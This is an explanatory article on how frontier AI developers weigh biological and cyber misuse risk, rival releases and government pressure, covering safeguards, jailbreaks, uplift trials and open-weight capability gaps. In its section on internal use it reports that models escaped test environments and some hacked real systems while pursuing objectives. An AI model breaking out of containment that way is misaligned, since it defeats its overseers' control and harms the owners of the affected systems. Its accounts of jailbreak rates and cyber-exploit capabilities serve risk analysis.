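# How frontier AI developers balance regulation, less cautious rivals and the risk of misuse

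## What problem does a frontier AI developer face?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that train such models must decide whether to release each new one, when, to whom, and with which protections against misuse. Three pressures affect this decision. The model may help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Rivals are working on similar models and may release them with fewer protections. Governments may press the developer to hold the model back, or may want it for themselves on terms the developer dislikes.

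In November 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, delayed the public release of its latest model by six weeks and limited its own employees' use of it (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, explained that the systems for catching misuse did not yet meet the standard Anthropic thought a more capable model needed. He added that the company might wait longer if it was still dissatisfied in January.

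Anthropic's main competitors are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, for years let anyone download its Llama models, and several Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, do the same with many of theirs. In the US government, the White House has intervened in individual releases, and CAISI, a Commerce Department body, tests frontier models. CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and changed its name again in 2026. California passed its own frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how the state carries it out will matter well beyond California. Outside evaluators include METR and SecureBio, which both now work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, with access like an employee's.

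### Misuse and the measures against it

Much of what makes a frontier model useful in biology or computer security also makes it dangerous there, a property usually called dual use. Both a programmer who wants to repair a software flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it must first find it. Google DeepMind gave the technology's "dual-use nature" as its reason for offering Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which finds and patches such flaws, only to governments and trusted partners, according to Paganini's *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI* (2026). In biology, the company is betting that models which could create new risks can also help prevent them through better pathogen surveillance and faster vaccine design, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

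Uplift is how much a model raises someone's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. For example, a model that repeats what is in a textbook gives little uplift to someone who already has the book.

Safeguards are measures that reduce misuse. Some are in the model itself, which the developer trains to refuse certain requests, and others surround it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy page (2026) preserves an October 2024 plan for the surrounding layers. Under that plan, the company first decides who gets which level of access. Separate AI systems called misuse classifiers then score each request, and each answer as the model writes it, so that they can block harmful material immediately. Slower monitoring checks the traffic afterwards. In one version, a model that needs little compute scans the text and passes anything suspicious to a stronger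 one. The plan also includes a procedure for patching the system once someone has found a way past the safeguards.

A jailbreak is a method of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than one that works once. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update (2025) estimated that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. Classifiers also produce false positives, which are harmless requests wrongly flagged, such as a virology student's homework question. A developer that tunes its classifier to miss fewer attackers will normally produce more of these false positives.

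Developers publish their plans for handling these problems in safety frameworks, which link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards ready before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during its development.

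Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of the commitments are voluntary, and companies revise them. Anthropic's policy went through eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which makes the commitments depend on what rivals do. Testing does not always show clearly which side of a threshold a model falls on. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons, according to the same report.

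### The range of release choices

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranked six ways to release a model from least to most open: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud access, downloadable and fully open. She treated who gets access as a further choice, since a developer can restrict a hosted model to selected people or open it to everyone.

The most closed option is to use a model only internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats even this as a deployment with its own precautions. Researchers first contain the model in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and the company tests and closely monitors it when employees use it. There is good reason for these precautions, as Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their test environments, and some hacked into real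 systems while pursuing an objective.

Under trusted access, a developer gives vetted users capabilities that it blocks for everyone else. The two criteria for such users in Anthropic's 2024 plan are how trustworthy they are and how beneficial their intended use is. In September 2026, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon first to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026). Subscribers to its AI Ultra plan were to get it once Google considered the model robust enough (Schenck, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

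General release makes a model available to the public or to any paying customer, usually through an app or an interface that lets other programs send it requests. The model stays on servers the developer controls. The researcher Toby Shevlane coined the term "structured access" for such arrangements. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises structured access as allowing the developer to enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access.

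The developer of an open-weight model releases its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer can then no longer enforce safeguards on other people's copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as spreading irreversibly across borders, with safeguards that users can remove fairly easily. One way to remove them is fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. But open-weight models also enable new research and give more people access to powerful tools, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2025). Solaiman worries that closed release concentrates power in a few rich companies and limits what outsiders can examine.

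A developer can withdraw a model from its staff, its partners or the public only while it controls every copy, so it cannot withdraw published weights. Withdrawal also stops only future use, and an attacker who already has a working exploit keeps it. A developer can also lose control of the copies. In 2022 Stability AI meant to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Still, an unsure developer has a reason to start with narrow access, because it can widen access at any time but cannot undo the publication of weights. This does not settle how long access should stay narrow.

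### GPT-2 and what came after

OpenAI tried a narrow release first in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), co-written by Amodei, then at OpenAI, listed the fears: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts on social media, spam and phishing. The company published a much smaller version, then released larger ones in steps over nine months while selected partners studied the risks. It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model and hoped to give the field time for discussion. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarised the complaints of many academics, including that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was after media hype. The EFF, a digital rights group,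 thought the release strategy "could have been much better" whether or not withholding the model was right. In a survey by partners at Cornell, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. Partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. When OpenAI finally released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. That report does not support the original fear, but it does not show the fear was baseless either, since only smaller versions were public for most of those months.

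With GPT-2, OpenAI was worried about convincing text that could be produced cheaply, whereas developers now worry about working cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI eventually made GPT-2's weights public. Solaiman, who looked at releases up to 2022, found that closed or limited access became more common for language models after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies. A company that hosts its model can keep adjusting the safeguards after launch, so release has become less of a single event. OpenAI's 2019 announcement mentioned governments mainly as bodies that should monitor the technology, but in 2026 governments are asking for restrictions on particular models.

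In May 2019, OpenAI defended its release of a mid-sized GPT-2 partly on the ground that many others could already train something similar. This argument, which is still used, is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists because of other models and tools. Absolute risk is the total risk a developer's model poses, whatever others have released. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a novice has a 1 in 100 chance of completing some harmful task with a search engine, 4 in 100 with a rival's model that is already public, and 5 in 100 with the new model. The new model adds four percentage points to the novice's chances if we ignore the rival's model, but only one if we count that model as part of what already exists. A developer could reasonably withhold the new model based on the first figure and release it based on the second.

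### How the pressures conflict

Stricter safeguards can drive customers away. If a classifier keeps blocking a biologist's legitimate questions, the biologist can switch to another company. In October 2026 Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against the company, as Constantin reported in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (2026). Delaying a release also gives rivals time to catch up. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models, which are strong at hacking, in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. He was answering a critic and had reason to stress the sacrifice, so his estimate is better evidence of how Anthropic sees the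 trade-off than of how much of its lead it lost.

Competition may strengthen safeguards as well as weaken them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but he thinks a company can also start a "race to the top". He describes one way this works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. But he admits that the effect is strongest for the leading company, and that a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the field.

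Withholding a model keeps it from defenders as well as attackers. Between February and June, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the Mythos-class models. This gave the partners time to find and fix flaws before attackers had equally capable tools, provided nobody else had a comparable model. But if attackers could get an equivalent elsewhere, the delay left every organisation outside the group worse off. Rivals can catch up quickly, and by October Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits.

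A government can act against a developer whose safeguards are too loose or one that refuses too much. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline in 2026 after the Trump administration complained of a jailbreak. That June, OpenAI restricted a new model at the administration's request, and within hours Anthropic announced that it had approval for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Governments are also customers, and an agency that wants a capability the developer's rules forbid can cancel its contracts or go to a rival with fewer rules. Restrictions also constrain some companies and not others, since an American order has no effect on a Chinese developer or on weights that people have already downloaded. Amodei wants to slow frontier development but rejects a complete halt,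 partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build the technology first.

Developers often justify their choices by pointing to "less cautious" rivals. That description is a judgement about particular safeguards, and it needs evidence each time. *Beyond the Binary* found large differences in safety practice between developers and no commonly adopted standard for when to release an advanced model openly. A company may have strict safeguards against biological misuse but weak ones against hacking. Another may publish its weights after removing dangerous material from the training data. A limited release is weak evidence of caution by itself, because the developer may be acting on a government's request, as OpenAI was in June. To show that one company is less careful than another about biology, an evaluator would have to give both models the same dangerous requests, try equally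 hard to jailbreak each, and compare the answers.

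## How do developers judge biological and cyber misuse risk?

Developers begin with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what skills and money the attacker has, and which step stops the attacker today. They then test whether a model would get the attacker past that step, compare the results with a capability threshold, and decide which safeguards the model needs. The threat model determines which tests are worth running. For example, a written test of the model's knowledge is directly relevant if a graduate who wants to make a known virus can't find a workable method, but almost irrelevant if the graduate has the method and keeps killing the cells in the dish.

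OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a danger only if there is a plausible and measurable way for the model to lead to severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be harm that older tools could not cause, and it must be either immediate or irreversible. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives "novices" (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without a human by using connected equipment. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, and top management accepts or rejects the recommendations.

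OpenAI measures uplift against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic against those available in 2023. Their thresholds therefore concern absolute risk, because help that a rival's chatbot already gives still counts. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead assesses marginal risk. The company tested whether novices planning to reconstruct a virus got more help from its Beam model than from Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material uplift, but the trial doesn't support that conclusion because it was very small, had a significant outlier and involved no laboratory work.

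### Written tests and expert red-teaming

The cheapest biology tests to run are question sets written by specialists. One, the Virology Capabilities Test, measures how well a model can help with practical laboratory problems. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). A year later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on a version with images, where experts averaged 0.221, according to Anthropic's system card, the developer's published report on the model's testing.

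Other tests give the model software tools and a longer task. *ABC-Bench* (2026) compares eight frontier models with 175 hours of work by human experts on tasks such as designing DNA sequences and programming a laboratory robot. The models matched or exceeded the experts. This matters for the threat model because much specialised biological software used to be too hard for outsiders to operate. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can now run some biological design tools by themselves, so more people could use them and experts can try far more designs than before.

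Many of these tests no longer separate one model from the next. Anthropic left out of the Mythos Preview card every biological test that an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, had saturated by scoring too near the top for the test to show further progress. On two long virology tasks that remained, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.91 for Claude Opus 4.6. If a model cannot answer a test's questions after a serious attempt to get its best performance, it probably cannot guide someone through the harder real task. Once a model passes, the developer loses that reassurance but learns little about how dangerous the model is. Anthropic acknowledges that it now relies more on noisy trends and the subjective impressions of its own staff.

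Expert red-teaming goes further than a fixed set of questions because specialists play the attacker, work with the model at length and judge how much it would have helped. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited more than a dozen experts and gave them a version without trained refusals. They rated uplift from 0, no better than a textbook or simple web search, to 4, rare insight that only a world-leading expert could offer. The median was 2, meaning specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. Several found that the model helped most in fields they knew least, though one warned that people may miss errors outside their own field. The experts also complained of needlessly complicated plans and of guesses that the model presented as confidently as established methods.

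Anthropic had decided in advance how it would interpret these ratings. It would treat a median of 2 or more as a meaningful sign that a model could help people with basic training make known weapons. For novel weapons, the threshold was a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three. Setting thresholds beforehand makes an unwelcome result harder to dismiss, but with so few experts, two or three opinions could still change the outcome.

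### Trials with human participants

An uplift trial directly measures AI's effect on people by comparing how well one group does with AI models and another does with only the internet. Two biology trials that came out in February 2026 seem at first to contradict each other.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based biology problems. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had programming experience, did longer tasks either with AI or with only the internet. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and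 could not use AI. The models often did better on their own than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory in summer 2025. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. About half the novices, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without misuse classifiers. The rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

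The group with AI did do somewhat better on individual steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

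The results are compatible if novices can get good answers on a screen but struggle to use them in the laboratory. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle the equipment. The models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices could not easily spot these errors. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, similarly suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

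The laboratory trial is still weak evidence that AI gives no uplift. Its planners had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology. Forecasters in this companion study also expected too much, with 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. Participants also received the materials and a working laboratory, which an attacker would have to obtain, and the models were those of mid-2025. Earlier laboratory trials are weaker still. Two in the comparison table of *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*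 (2026) had eight and ten participants, and neither established an effect. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

People with more training may gain more. In a trial for the Mythos Preview card, biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 errors that would each make the whole attempt fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors and did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. The ten with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and Anthropic would have considered the result notable only below 1.8 errors. The results are also noisy. An earlier group with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, perhaps because it could spread the 16 hours over four days instead of three.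 Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic describes as difficult even for experts.

### Acting before there was proof

Anthropic had almost none of this evidence in May 2025, when it had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4. The same comparison table shows that participants in Anthropic's own trial did 2.53 times as well at planning how to acquire a biological weapon with Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as well with the smaller Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants.

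At the time, Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. All its earlier models were at level 2, with trained refusals and protection against opportunistic theft. Level 3, or ASL-3, was meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. The policy required ASL-3 if a model crossed the threshold or if Anthropic had not established that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic announced that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 but was applying it anyway. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying that if the company could not rule out uplift to a novice terrorist, "we want to bias towards caution".

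Under ASL-3, Anthropic introduced misuse classifiers focused on such weapons, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy the model. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided to prepare these measures around the time of its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them. The company wanted to practise before the protections became essential, and reserved the right to relax them if further tests showed they were unnecessary for Opus 4.

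OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate software, as High in biology. In April it had written that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe biological risks, even without safeguards. It called the July decision precautionary and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology too.

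Waiting for proof would have been impractical. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which included Opus 4, began a month after that model's release and reported its results eight months later, when developers had already moved on to newer models. Waiting also risked an epidemic, which a developer cannot undo, whereas unneeded safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate biologists but can be removed. The trial did not show that the models of mid-2025 had crossed either company's threshold, but it left open enough possibility of real uplift that the precaution still looks reasonable.

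A precautionary rule has a drawback besides the false positives. If a developer applies strong safeguards whenever it is unsure whether a model is dangerous, outsiders cannot infer from the safeguards that it is. Anthropic now says that if the matching protections are already in place, it may analyse less closely whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

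The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic calls this threshold CB-1 in its system cards.

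The second, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if it can replace, from design to deployment, the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing such weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. With only the AI models of 2023, that team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

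The Mythos Preview card earlier defined CB-2 as the ability to "significantly help" such teams. Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading, many models already did this by making researchers more productive, and said it would probably revise the text. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold among its policy changes. The new wording is more precise about what Anthropic fears and harder to meet. In the June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had judged that the model did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the old wording.

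The judgement has stayed the same since then. In September Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. For Mythos 5.2 in November, teams worked with the model for up to 16 hours on scenarios about rare earths or bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but he describes the method as gathering data and then going by "vibes". He asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. The low feasibility scores fit Anthropic's conclusion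 even though the reports save more time, but the results don't show how close the model is to the threshold.

### Tests of hacking ability

Testers can measure cyber capability more directly than biological capability because the attack takes place in software. They can run an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, and check whether it gives them control of a test machine. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model can reach the Critical threshold by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

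Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos Preview could, on its own, find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in major operating systems and web browsers. That description appears to meet OpenAI's High cyber threshold and part of its Critical one. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, and the company noted that the policy did not require it to withhold the model. It still limited the model to its cyber-defence partners, in what became Project Glasswing. The hacking results influenced that release more than any biological threshold did.

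The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview and reported that it was the first model to complete a 32-step intrusion into a simulated corporate network without human assistance, according to Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*. Mozilla reported that the model had found more than 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. The network exercise shows that the model could connect many steps into one attack, but the Firefox result is better evidence of how it performs on real software. Neither result shows how the model would perform against a security team that notices the intruder and responds.

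Later models score higher. Mythos 5 reached 78% on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws, and was modestly ahead of Mythos Preview at skills like exploit development. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports that the model scored 89.6% on the CVE Rediscovery test, against 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. On CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, Mythos 5.1 61.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber 61%. OpenAI's model is not necessarily weaker, because each laboratory's scores come from different tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2, the public version, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with strong safeguards added. The Mythos scores therefore show what an attacker might get from Fable after a successful jailbreak.

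Real attacks provide a check on these numbers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented login details that did not work. In February 2026 Amazon's security researchers described an attacker with limited skills who had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries. The attacker relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and moved on from well-defended targets. In both cases AI mainly let the attackers use ordinary methods on a larger scale. Both attacks predate the release of Mythos Preview, so they are poor guides to what criminals could do with a model that finds new flaws by itself.

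### Why the two domains call for different decisions

Dual use is common in cyber security. Defenders routinely write exploits to confirm that flaws are serious, and attack their own networks to test them, so a developer that blocks this work weakens its customers' defences. Far fewer people need detailed help with making a dangerous virus, so blocking that help does society less harm, even if some biologists lose useful answers.

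Mistakes are also easier to correct in cyber. Once a company knows about a flaw, it can publish a repair, and the same model that found the flaw may help write it. This takes time, and some organisations never install the repair, but each one that does is safer from that attack. Vaccines against a virus that spreads between people take much longer to develop and distribute, and people may die in the meantime. A developer can therefore reasonably demand less evidence of danger before restricting a biological capability than a cyber one.

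A biological attacker still has to do the laboratory work, where most novices in the trial failed with or without AI. A cyber attacker can use a model's output immediately and repeat the attack against thousands of targets. Serious cyber misuse is therefore likely to be more frequent, but the worst biological outcome is far more severe. A single scale for "dangerous capability" would hide this difference, and it would be a mistake to apply a strict biological rule to security work without considering how many defenders it would block.

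### Who checks the developer's judgement

Most of the evidence about particular models comes from the companies that want to sell them. At Anthropic, internal specialists document the results and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Anthropic hires outside experts for red-teaming and uses tests by organisations such as SecureBio, but it chooses the experts, sets the threshold for a notable result and writes the conclusion. Even the independent laboratory trial received some of its funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, which advised on aspects of the design but had no authority over it.

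Developers also have reasons to be candid, since an attack using their model would be disastrous for them, and Anthropic publishes many unflattering details. But Anthropic's most important biological judgements now depend on interpretation, where an outsider's view would help most. Government institutes can provide that view only if they get access in time. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time it had left the institute out (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

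## What do rivals release, and how far behind are they?

Restricting a model keeps its capabilities from attackers only until they can get similar ones elsewhere. How long that takes depends on how fast rivals catch up and whether their safeguards work.

Both American and Chinese companies publish the weights of some models and keep others on their own servers. According to data from Epoch AI, a research group, Meta offered its Muse Spark model of April 2026 only through an interface to its own servers, as did xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with Grok 4 in 2025. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but kept Qwen 3.6 Plus on its servers. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which is much weaker than its best model. It scores 140.8 on Epoch's capability index, against 150.0 for GPT-5, which came out the same week. The open-weight models that worry American developers most in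 2026 come from Chinese companies, above all Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

### The overall gap

Epoch's index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. This rule favors open models, because it treats one as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of many re-estimates, each based on a random resample of the benchmark results. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's own estimated score to be higher, the gap is six months. Epoch's analysis of January 2023 to October 2025 had found a gap of three months, so by this measure open models were not catching up.

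CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2, released in June, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a gap of six months. In April, CAISI had found a gap of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI measures the gap by finding the American model with about the same ability as the Chinese one. It estimates ability from results on 15 benchmarks, using a method from educational testing. The method assumes that each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time.

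Estimates of the gap depend heavily on the benchmark. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model only 3.4 months older. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public ones. GLM-5.2 fits that pattern. Its developer, Z.ai, placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on that test and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Their scores were closer on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, at 75.3% and 87.1%.

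These methods all start with an open model and find the earlier closed model that matches it. A developer deciding whether to restrict a model instead needs to know how long open models take to reach a given level after a closed model first does. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures this by recording when each kind of model first crosses a given benchmark score. On one benchmark, open models took about ten months to catch up, with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, even though that model was less than ten months behind the frontier. An average lag of four months can therefore hide skills that open models take much longer to match.

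### The gap in hacking and biology

The most detailed cyber estimate is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in the summer of 2026. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that normally need a security expert. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to link many steps, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall there from poor planning rather than weak hacking skills. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

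Open models may not match today's best closed model in four months, even if the current gap is four months. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 equal to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, but by then Anthropic had built the far stronger Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, where models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

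The next open models closed part of that gap. In July the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same exercise. But Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in 20 on average. In the simulated 32-step corporate intrusion that Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, on a network with no defenders watching.

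Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, is considerably better at cyber tasks than Kimi K3. This weakens the case made in a newsletter article, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which took Kimi K3's results as a sign that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison and the alarm, but others found something similar. The security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, its best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In October, Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months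 behind the closed frontier on an index of cyber tests.

Epoch AI also tried a practical attack, which it reports in *Open-weight models*. Mozilla publishes the code for a Firefox fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim. A model half a year behind the frontier can evidently still be very useful to a criminal.

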